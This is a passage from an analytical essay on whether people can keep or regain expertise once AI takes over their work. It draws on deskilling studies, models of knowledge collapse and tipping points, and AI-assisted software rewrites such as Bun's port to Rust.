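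Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Okumura and colleagues also measured unaided work during a period of AI use. The results may conflict less than they seem to. Given the margins of error, the experienced Norwegians' rate could have fallen to as low as about 23% or risen to as high as about 31%, and the Polish doctors' rate could have fallen by between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The two studies measured slightly different things, but a real loss of two to five points would be compatible with both.

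Experts who keep doing a job with a machine's help probably lose little or none of their unaided skill, but Lorania's dispatchers stopped doing the job altogether.

### What pilots forget

Pilots are closer to that case, because cockpit automation has taken over whole tasks. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly, but their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly.

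Casner and colleagues looked for the same split in 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers took away different parts of the automation in a simulator. The pilots mostly handled the aircraft well, apart from some trouble holding the right speed, although only two of them ever practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells a pilot which way to steer.

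The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to give up the landing and climb away, most of them by several kilometres.

The researchers also disabled the system that warns pilots of faulty instruments and made some instruments give false readings. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but three-quarters still followed it away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots worked out the problem. But 15 also slowed down so far that they set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few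 familiar failures.

This evidence suggests that the ability to find faults fades first, and a Loranian dispatcher would need that part of comprehension most in an emergency. She might still remember how to start a power station long after she could no longer tell which of two contradictory readings was false. However, Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so some of the 16 may never have been good at these tasks. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that people keep a skill better if they follow what the machine is doing, but it could also be because some pilots are simply less attentive than others.

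### Beginners who never learn

Most of the evidence on beginners comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some developers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar software library, then tested everyone without it. The study had 52 developers, mostly junior, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic, which published the study, reports that the AI users averaged 50% on the test and the others 67%. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did better than only about 23% of those who worked without AI. The AI users were also not significantly faster.

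The gap was widest on debugging, or finding faults in code. The group without AI had run into more errors while working, and The Decoder notes that this apparently helped them understand the core ideas.

Later studies tested newer tools or waited longer. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users worked faster and more accurately but did far worse on questions about their own code. Among the agent users, weaker students submitted code as good as the stronger students' code but understood it less, so a teacher who marked only the code could not have told them apart. Agent users still preferred the agent, although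 they felt they understood less.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, compared students who used ChatGPT with students who searched the web. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the programming tasks, and the web searchers scored 69%. On a quiz about their work straight afterwards, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the web searchers 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less during the tasks.

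AI does not always affect understanding. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read short programs with and without AI. Their scores were close to the maximum either way, so the test could hardly have revealed a benefit.

In one experiment, the AI users scored higher. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, describes a trial in which Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of 211 people access to an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it under supervision. Access raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, so the average AI user did better than about 61% of the other group. Most of the gain remained a week later.

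### Who does the thinking

The most likely explanation for these opposite results is that people used the AI differently. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains went mainly to participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more, about as well as the group without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

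But in both experiments, the participants chose how to use the AI. Keen or able learners may ask for explanations more often, and might have done well anyway. A better test randomly assigns the kind of help. Fan describes one by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. An ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version of the same model that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm to exam scores.

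Making learners do more of the work is not always enough. In another trial in Fan's review, students who received only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than students who were told what to fix, and many beginners could not act on the questions. The best result came from a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. Fan considers it a strong explanation that results depend on who does the thinking, but says it is unproven because no trial has directly controlled how people think. Fan also warns that this research cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population.

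An AI that marked apprentices' attempts at dispatch could therefore help Lorania a lot, as long as someone could check its marking. But an apprentice with a shift to finish may prefer the tool that gives her the answer, as Balepur's students did. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that practice habits changed across successive groups of competitive programmers in a way consistent with greater use of AI, but its tests could not establish that AI had caused the change.

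### Relearning is faster than learning

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. The memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus described this in 1885, and psychologists call the difference "savings". If someone needed 20 readings to learn a poem and eight to relearn it years later, the savings are (20 − 8)/20, or 60%. With the same savings, a retired Loranian dispatcher who had trained for three years would need a little over 14 months to retrain.

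Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, expect skills lost to AI to return in this way. They argue that the delay is still the real danger in fields such as aviation and medicine, because the skill is missing when someone needs it. In Lorania, a 14-month delay would be disastrous if the grid were down, but tolerable if a simpler system could run it in the meantime.

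Only people who once learned a skill have savings when they relearn it, so an apprentice who only ever watched the AI has none. For a country, this makes the evidence about beginners more worrying than the evidence about experts. A generation of rusty dispatchers could recover their skills fairly quickly. But if the next generation never learned, Lorania would lose that advantage when the last of the old dispatchers died.

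### The company that switched off its accounting software

A Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees found out what its accountants had forgotten when it withdrew software that had been doing part of their work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the case under invented names. The company had used the software, which the paper calls FixSyst, for more than a decade to keep track of fixed assets such as machinery.

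Companies spread the cost of such assets over several years, which accountants call depreciation. Finnish rules let a company record a different amount in its accounts than it reports for tax. It might deduct €2,500 of a machine's cost in its accounts but only €2,000 for tax, and save the other €500 to deduct later. Someone has to track these differences, because a mismatch is very hard to trace after a few years. FixSyst tracked them automatically and filled in the tax forms.

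The accountants had good reason to trust the software. Neither the auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports, and the supplier updated it whenever the law changed. It also had a built-in guide to its reasoning, which the accountants rarely opened. When they went to seminars on new tax rules, they felt the lessons were meant for the software.

In 2015 the company replaced FixSyst and its general accounting system with a single new system that did not automate this work. Managers asked the accountants what the new system should include, but the accountants could not give a full list because they did not know everything FixSyst did. The company rejected the function that allocated depreciation differences as a "luxury feature". Nobody did the allocations by hand because nobody knew they were needed, and two years of them were missing by the time mismatched figures in the balance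 sheet revealed the error.

One of the two accountants who did this work had known how to do it before FixSyst and had forgotten. The other had started after the software arrived and had never learned. Both had to work it out, and they used almost everything within reach:

- They read the regulations and the accounting literature.
- They copied FixSyst's old tax form into a spreadsheet to reconstruct its logic.
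- They opened old customer records in FixSyst, which was still installed, and compared them with their own calculations.
- They solved problems together and wrote manuals for new staff.
- They took courses run by the chamber of commerce.
- They paid FixSyst's supplier for advice on the hardest cases.

It worked, but the first accountant, who had previously done mainly general accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and disliked the change. Her manager was glad that the staff understood the figures again and could tell when a number looked wrong. He still thought automation was the right choice because profit margins in the business were so thin.

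The study covers only one company, where the researchers could find only three people who had used both systems. They relied on interviews and did not test anyone's skill or record how long relearning took. But it is a rare account of people recovering a skill after the machine was gone, and it supports the optimists in several respects. The accountants used the old system to relearn the job it had done, and this did no harm because they could check the results against the regulations.

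It also shows that a loss can stay hidden, so Lorania would do well to run any replacement alongside the dispatch AI before switching over. The accountants' mistake remained in the books until someone found it, but a grid that lacked an essential function could fail within seconds.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls this kind of loss "capability debris", meaning the judgement and expertise that an organisation still lacks after it has withdrawn an AI system. Frimpong argues that the organisation may be short of skilled staff, practical know-how and confidence, which is a case of hysteresis. Organisations often assume instead that the old abilities will return by themselves. The idea rests partly on the accounting study, so the two are not independent evidence. Capability debris need not be permanent, since the accountants recovered most of what they had lost.

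They could do so largely because other people still had the knowledge. The supplier employed experts, the chamber of commerce had teachers, and the tax office would eventually have noticed a serious error. The beginners in the programming studies were learning subjects that thousands of other people knew well, and the endoscopists and pilots had many colleagues who could retrain them.

Nobody has measured what happens when a whole profession has to relearn a skill after its last teachers have gone. Most of these studies tested people within hours, months or a few years of using the machine, and even the accounting software had been in place for little more than a decade. Some researchers have fitted models to such data to estimate what might happen over longer periods, but these estimates are no substitute for observations. If Lorania waited forty years, it would have no former dispatchers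 who could relearn the job faster than beginners, and perhaps no foreign dispatchers to hire.

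## Models of a tipping point in human expertise

Researchers have built several mathematical models of how human expertise might disappear, and three of them contain a tipping point. The tipping point depends on how many people practise a skill in one model, how much a community knows in another, and how good AI becomes in the third. The models also differ on whether people could recover afterwards.

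### Groups too small to keep a skill

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these grew rarer over several thousand years and then vanished from the archaeological record. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that such skills disappeared because too few people were left to learn from one another.

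In the model, N people practise a skill and each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. The most common result falls short of the original by an amount a, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. Results vary by an amount b, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation can copy them instead.

Larger groups have better best performers. On average, the most skilled person is b × ln N above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy falls short of that person by a − 0.577b, where 0.577 is a constant that comes from the type of bell-like curve Henrich assumes. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the difference between the two:

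change = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can keep the skill:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

N* is about 616 people if a is seven times b, and about 4,550 if a is nine times b. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 effective learners for a typical skill, which would be enough to maintain the easier skill but not the harder one. This would explain why stone tools on the island improved slightly while bone tools disappeared. By the same formula, Lorania's original 300 dispatchers could maintain skills with a ratio of up to about 6.3, and 30 dispatchers only up to about 4.0. Nobody has measured the ratio for electricity dispatch.

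Prospects for recovery are fairly good in this model. The first equation can be written as b × ln(N/N*), so a group half the critical size loses skill at the same rate as a group twice the critical size gains it. The tipping point depends on the number of learners, not on how far their skill has fallen. If Lorania recruited enough apprentices while somebody still had some of the skill, the average would start to rise again. Henrich mentions a possible example from the Banks Islands in the Pacific, where people had lost the ability to build canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century they were slowly regaining it, although their canoes were still cruder than the old ones. In a group that stayed too small, someone might reinvent a lost technique, but it would probably decay again as others copied it.

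### Disputes over Tasmania and paper planes

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their climate. Henrich replies that foragers in Tierra del Fuego, where the climate was similar but harsher, used nets, bows, barbed spears and bone tools. The evidence for a decline is also disputed. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but still made more complex things, including clothes and canoes. If the review is right, the pattern that the model explains did not occur.

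Laboratory tests have had mixed results. Fay and colleagues had 543 students build paper planes, most of them in chains of eight "generations". Each student in a chain could study one, two or four planes from the previous generation. Chains with more planes to study started with better ones to copy, but only the chains with a single plane to study improved, by about 1.2 metres of flight. Fay and colleagues suspect that students with several planes to study could not keep them all in mind and so copied less accurately, which in Henrich's terms would mean that a increased along with N.

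Larger groups did better in some experiments that let learners pick out the best example. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one in which people who could learn complex knots from five others did much better than those who could learn from only one. These groups are far too small to test a threshold of hundreds or thousands of people. Contact with outsiders may matter as much as size. In a simulation of African hunter-gatherers, *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* found that even sparse populations could keep their skills if they adopted them from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them. Lorania might therefore preserve its dispatchers' skills better by sending them to work abroad than by hiring a few more at home.

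### Learning from weaker teachers

Henrich assumes that everyone can learn from the best. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) examines what happens when automation makes that harder. In its economic model, beginners do routine work for an expert and learn the expert's skill in return. They have no savings and cannot borrow against their future earnings, so labour is all they can offer a top expert in exchange for training.

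If a machine takes over part of the routine work, top experts need fewer beginners. Suppose the best dispatcher used to train four apprentices and now needs only two. The other two train under less skilled dispatchers and later pass on weaker skills themselves. Output rises as soon as the machine arrives, but it may grow more slowly afterwards, even if as many beginners have jobs as before. The opposite can happen if the machine saves the best experts enough time to run more projects and take on more apprentices.

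Ide's model has no tipping point. Each beginner becomes exactly as skilled as their mentor, so no skill is lost between generations and automation can only slow progress. Ide cites early evidence of weaker employment among junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, but this evidence does not cover who those workers later learned from.

### When good advice removes the reason to learn

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about why people learn. It assumes that good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how voltage behaves on a long power line, applies to many cases. Context-specific knowledge, such as tonight's load in northern Lorania, is about the case at hand and is useless without general knowledge to interpret it.

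When people work on a problem, they can learn things that help others as well as themselves. An engineer who investigates a strange voltage drop on her line fixes the line, and she may also write a note that helps hundreds of other engineers. She gains little from the note herself, so she ignores its value to others when she decides how hard to work. Economists call this benefit to others an externality. If an AI tells her what is wrong with her line, she makes a better decision but has less reason to investigate, so engineers write fewer notes.

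Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate facts that matter to everyone. E is what their effort adds in one period, and V is how much the world changes in that time, which makes old knowledge less useful. The next period's stock is

1 / (1/(X + E) + V)

People who understand a subject benefit more from studying a particular case, so they put more effort into it. When knowledge falls, people put in less effort, which reduces knowledge further.

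Whether knowledge can fall to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is four. Near zero, if knowledge falls by a factor of 100, the reward for effort falls by a factor of 10, and the effort needed to keep knowledge steady falls by a factor of 10,000. With an elasticity of three, people cut their effort by a factor of 1,000, which leaves more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of five, they cut it by a factor of 100,000, which is too much to sustain the remaining knowledge, so it falls to zero.

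When the elasticity is below four, more accurate AI advice lowers the long-run stock of knowledge but does not destroy it. Above four there can be two stable states, one with plenty of knowledge and one with none, separated by a tipping point. An invented example shows how AI moves them. Suppose the elasticity is five, and let B be the amount people's effort would add each period if a lack of general knowledge never reduced its value. More accurate advice lowers B. If each person's own effort is small enough not to change the reward for further effort, the results are as follows, with knowledge as a percentage of the highest possible level:

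| B | Tipping point | Upper stable level |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6% | 54% |
| 12 | 9.5% | 45% |
| 10.5 | 16% | 33% |
| 9 | none | none, so knowledge falls to zero |

As B falls, the tipping point and the upper level move towards each other. They meet when B is about 10.1 and knowledge is a little under a quarter of the maximum. Any further improvement in the AI leaves collapse as the only outcome. People in this example respond so strongly to the reward for effort that an AI reducing it by 8.5% would lower B from 14 to 9.

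### A moratorium that has to come in time

Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate advice can leave people better off in the long run, while very accurate advice leaves them worse off. They propose a two-phase policy. A regulator would first suppress all AI advice, so that people had to learn for themselves and knowledge could recover. It would then allow advice again, but permanently cap its accuracy at the level best for long-run welfare.

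In this model, the regulator can therefore reverse a collapse by acting before knowledge falls below the tipping point that applies without AI advice. In the example, suppose B is 14 without AI and 9 with it, and the planned cap would leave B at 12. If the moratorium began when knowledge had fallen to 8%, it would need to last about 17 periods to raise knowledge above 9.5%, after which the cap would be safe. If it began at 5%, knowledge would keep falling. A period has no specified length in the model, so the 17 periods could be months or generations.

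If engineers share their notes more widely, society can also tolerate more accurate AI before collapse becomes inevitable, although the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the size of the community. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that AI would erode knowledge without eliminating it in professions with mandatory training. In Lorania, a licensing exam that dispatchers had to pass without the AI could keep their knowledge from disappearing entirely.

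### Critics of the knowledge-collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the externality is real but raise five objections to the model. The most important is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. It probably differs between occupations, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability. With an elasticity of four, a 10% fall in the reward for effort would cut effort by about a third, which seems large for a licensed dispatcher but not for a student finishing homework.

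They also object that AI can produce general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AI might also help people turn a private solution into a public document. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. When they let AI add to general knowledge independently in their model, the lowest stable level of that knowledge is above zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. But adding to general knowledge does not guarantee that people comprehend more, because they may not be able to use the additions. Mathematicians, for example, could check some of the AI-generated proofs of 2026 before they could explain them.

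Their other objections are less damaging. The division into two kinds of knowledge does leave out new skills, such as judging an AI's work, but it is unclear how far those skills would help someone repair a grid. Earlier alarms about writing and printing were exaggerated, though Kallel and El Louadi concede that those tools did not do people's reasoning for them. They also doubt that any company would make its own product less accurate, or that governments could verify an international cap. But Lorania's grid company could withhold AI advice from its own trainees without an international agreement.

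Some evidence suggests that people are sharing less of what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites.

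Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same kind of learner and responds to the same incentives. Real communities also have older experts who teach because they care about their successors, their profession or their reputation, and AI advice does not remove those motives. Robbins argues that these experts would keep adding to general knowledge even when beginners made no effort, so knowledge would not settle at zero.

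If retired experts in the example above add just 0.1% of the maximum stock each period, knowledge can still fall when B is 9, but it settles at about 5%. Suspending the AI at that point leads to a full recovery, whereas without the retired experts 5% is already too low. The trap therefore requires that almost nobody teach for its own sake. Lorania's retired dispatchers could keep recovery possible for as long as they lived.

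### Two equations for skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make the strongest claims about irreversibility. Their model follows two quantities over time. H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The equation for capability is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part describes learning. People learn at a rate α, they learn faster if they already have some skill, and they learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. The small number ε, set at 0.01, allows some learning even from zero. The second part describes forgetting, at a rate β, which gets faster as people delegate more. The equation for delegation is

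dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. They also imitate others, and δ is the strength of this social pressure. D̄ is the average share that everyone delegates.

When K is below 1, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with complete delegation. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some random variation, starting with skill of about 0.8 and delegating about a tenth of their tasks. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at a K of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90, and 0.045 at 0.95, so they put the threshold near 0.85. When they compared AI exam scores with those of human experts, GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, so AI may already have crossed the threshold.

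The threshold of 0.85 depends heavily on how the simulation starts, as well as on the AI. When people begin with skill of 0.95 and delegate only 2% of their tasks, they stay close to full skill for any K below 1 in the equations without random variation. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

They also tested a rule requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI. With K at 0.90, the rule raised average skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They emphasise this 92% improvement, but 0.305 is still well below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. Only a 40% requirement raised skill above that level, to 0.528. Unreliable AI had a similar effect, because people had to practise whenever it failed. Skill was 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.127 when it never failed.

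### Centuries, or a few weeks?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They base this on a recovery time of about 1/(αε), or 100/α. But that figure assumes people go on learning as slowly as they did at the start, whereas in the equation they learn faster as their skill grows. With delegation set to zero, the time needed to go from no skill to half of full skill is

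ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / (α(1 + ε))

When ε is 0.01, the recovery time is about 4.6/α, less than a twentieth of 100/α. With the α of 0.05 used in the simulations, that is about 92 time units. The paper gives about 2,000 units for the same recovery in one place and 77.8 in another. The second figure is almost exactly what the equation produces if people start with 1% of full skill. Making ε a hundred times smaller would only double the recovery time.

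The real duration depends on α, which has three different values in the paper. When Park and colleagues fitted the model to studies of deskilling, including the Polish colonoscopy study, they set α to 1 and estimated only the rate of forgetting. Taken literally, this value would mean a doctor could go from no skill to half of full skill in less than five weeks. But the studies contain no information about relearning, so the value is only a convention.

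Their only estimate of α, 0.013, comes from mathematics scores in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They used results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a stand-in for delegation. This α gives a recovery time of about 350 units. They do not state the unit, but it is probably years. Even with complete delegation, their forgetting rate would lower a score of 500 by only about two points per unit, yet the average for OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, fell by 28 points. A fall that large could happen in 19 years but not in the six intervals between tests. If the unit is years, the uncertainty in α puts the recovery time anywhere from about 120 to 570 years.

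School scores cannot support such a number. PISA tests different teenagers each time, so it cannot track anyone losing a skill and then relearning it. Internet use almost always rose, so the data include no period after the technology went away. No country came close to zero skill. The scores also reflect changes in schools and in who attends them, and 17 points of the 28-point decline came between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed many schools.

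A simpler problem is that H combines how much learners know with how much help they can get, and these can be very different. Every child starts out knowing no mathematics, but many learn a good deal of it in ten years because teachers and textbooks already exist. Lorania could have thousands of capable engineers who know nothing about dispatch, and a complete set of manuals that none of them have read. In the model, that country is the same as one with no engineers and no manuals.

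### Which assumptions create the tipping points

If people need skill to learn more skill, recovery starts slowly, but this does not by itself prevent it. In the equations of Park and colleagues, people who delegate nothing always recover as long as ε is above zero. With an α of 0.05 and a forgetting rate of 0.03, skill still grows from a low level if people delegate less than 62.5% of their tasks. People stay dependent because the AI is better than they are, so they keep choosing to delegate.

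The incentive to rely on AI also causes the collapse described by Acemoglu and colleagues, since shared knowledge falls when people no longer find learning worthwhile. In both models, a government able to make people practise could reverse the decline, at least if it acted in time. The pessimists' premise about competition therefore matters more than their premise about lost experts. Henrich's threshold arises because people usually copy a skill imperfectly, with or without such an incentive. A country could get back above it by training more people or by learning from foreigners.

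Better data could test each of these mechanisms. For Henrich's model, researchers could measure how far apprentices fall short of the best person they learn from, and how much they vary, in professions of different sizes. For the elasticity of effort, Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting what their members contribute publicly. Researchers would have to separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, because Kallel and El Louadi expect the second group to matter more for a collapse. They warn that even this comparison would show only a short-run response.

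Testing whether relearning has a threshold would require taking AI away and watching people recover. Researchers could randomly assign trainees who had never done a job unaided to groups with several experienced teachers, one teacher, or only written records. They would also need to vary how much the trainees already knew and follow them long enough to see whether slow groups caught up. If the time to competence rose gradually as teachers and prior skill were removed, there would be little sign of a tipping point. If it rose sharply once teaching or prior skill fell below some level, or if some groups never improved, that would support the pessimists' view with evidence that existing models cannot provide.

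## Can people catch up with systems that keep changing?

The Finnish accountants who took over the work of FixSyst had to reconstruct a program that had stopped changing, so what they learned about it one month was still true the next. An engineer who studies Lorania's dispatch AI has a harder job because the grid company retrains it every few months, and each time some of what she has learned goes out of date. Even with good records and good teachers, she might never catch up.

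### A simple catch-up model

Suppose a system has N parts. People study r parts a month, always choosing ones they do not yet understand. Each month a share d of the parts changes, and people have to study those parts again. If they currently understand K parts, they gain r and lose d × K, so their understanding stops growing when

K = r/d

If a system has 10,000 parts, a team studies 200 of them each month and 5% change each month, the number of parts the team understands levels off at 4,000, or 40% of the system. Starting from nothing, the team would understand about 1,800 parts after a year, 2,800 after two years and 3,800 after five. If the system did not change, the team would understand all of it after 50 months.

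The team would have to study 500 parts a month to keep understanding all 10,000. If it couldn't, the company would have to freeze the system while the team caught up. At 200 parts a month, a team that already understood 4,000 parts would need another 30 months to study the remaining 6,000.

Understanding 40% of the parts is less useful than it sounds, because many faults involve several parts at once. If a fault involves three parts picked at random, the chance that the team understands all three is 0.4³, or about 6%.

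There is no tipping point here. Even after misunderstanding a system for a century, people could catch up if it were frozen, provided they could still study 200 parts a month. They may well lose that ability, given the earlier findings about teachers and practice. But constant change alone makes ignorance permanent only if nobody can slow the change.

### Five months to explain half an hour

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the "flash crash". The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, and a few shares in large companies sold for a cent. Staff of the two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint explanation on 30 September, 147 days later.

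They attributed a large role to one investment company's program, which was selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought contracts from it and passed them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the program had accounted for less than 9% of trading while it was active. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The regulators' report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty the following year, but researchers still disagreed about how much he or the selling program had contributed to the crash.

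The investigators were slow even though they were studying a fixed record. The trades of 6 May could no longer change, so in the model d was zero for the event itself. Much of the difficulty was in assembling the record, because trading was spread over many exchanges and private venues and no database combined their orders. The market they wanted to protect kept changing while they worked.

The SEC's remedy was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database meant to follow every order for shares and options from start to finish. The SEC proposed it three weeks after the crash, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting share orders in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and the customer records were not complete until 2024. In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost at most $55 million a year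 to run, but by 2025 the annual budget was close to $250 million. That year the SEC dropped the requirement to report customers' names and addresses, and a federal appeals court struck down the order dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers.

Most of that delay came from arguments over money, privacy and contractors, and little of it from limits on what people can understand. A government like Lorania's could do much better than ten years if it wanted to, but r depends on institutions as well as clever engineers, and institutions may be slow even after a scare.

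### Half a million lines in eleven days

Programmers face this catch-up problem when they rewrite software by hand. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical case in which a team expects to need nine months. After nine months it needs another six, because colleagues have kept adding features to the old program, and after fifteen months it still isn't finished. If each round of catching up takes two-thirds as long as the last, the rewrite takes 27 months in total, unless someone bans new features until it is done.

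AI agents can now write code faster than most programs change. Bun, which Anthropic owns, is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that this took 11 days with one engineer overseeing it and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or security holes.

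AI agents translating a program do not always keep up with changes to the original. According to a developer quoted by Willison (2026), agents spent a little over three weeks translating the 185,000 lines of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and the curl project merged more than 300 changes in that time. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) treats such changes as normal and describes using a model to translate a changing program continuously, with public tests of AI agents guiding the corrections. The Python version has 41,000 lines, compared with 648,000 in the Rust original. If AI could make other systems that much shorter, people would have much less code to study, though short code can be dense.

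The best evidence about Bun's maintainers is Sumner's own account. He had the agents keep the structure of the old code, file by file, so that the team would recognise it. He thinks anyone who understood the Zig version understands the Rust one. He read a lot of the new code alongside the old, but relied heavily on AI reviewers and on a test suite that makes about a million checks.

The port also introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, and most of them came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. One such line checked for an error and also added a file to a list. The Zig version always ran that line, but Rust leaves such checks out of the finished product, so the file was never added. A maintainer who relied on the resemblance would have misread these lines. Nineteen faults is few for a program of this size, and the claim that understanding survived the port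 may well be mostly true, but nobody seems to have tested the team's understanding.

Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project and has fallen out badly with Sumner, criticizes the rewrite in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch mistakes in a million lines of "unreviewed slop" when they had missed so many bugs in the original. "Unreviewed" is unfair, since AI reviewers went over every line. But his point about tests is a good one, and it matters even more for comprehension, because a program can pass every test without anyone knowing why it works.

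The period after the port may be more worrying than the port itself. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that the number of proposed changes from Bun's bot awaiting a decision rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days in July, or about 67 a day. One person spending ten minutes on each for eight hours a day would get through 48, too few to stop the queue from growing. Many of the proposals may never enter the program, but a lot of the bot's work does seem to. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, found 15,800 saved changes by the bot in a single month, against 790 by Sumner, and quotes Sumner as saying that most proposals now come from "Claude prompting Claude". At five minutes each, reading the bot's changes would be a full-time job for about eight people. The first stable release in Rust came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the port was merged,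 and Bun (2026) counts more than 2,900 fixed issues in it. The software may be improving while the share of it that anyone has read shrinks.

### What the other rewrites add

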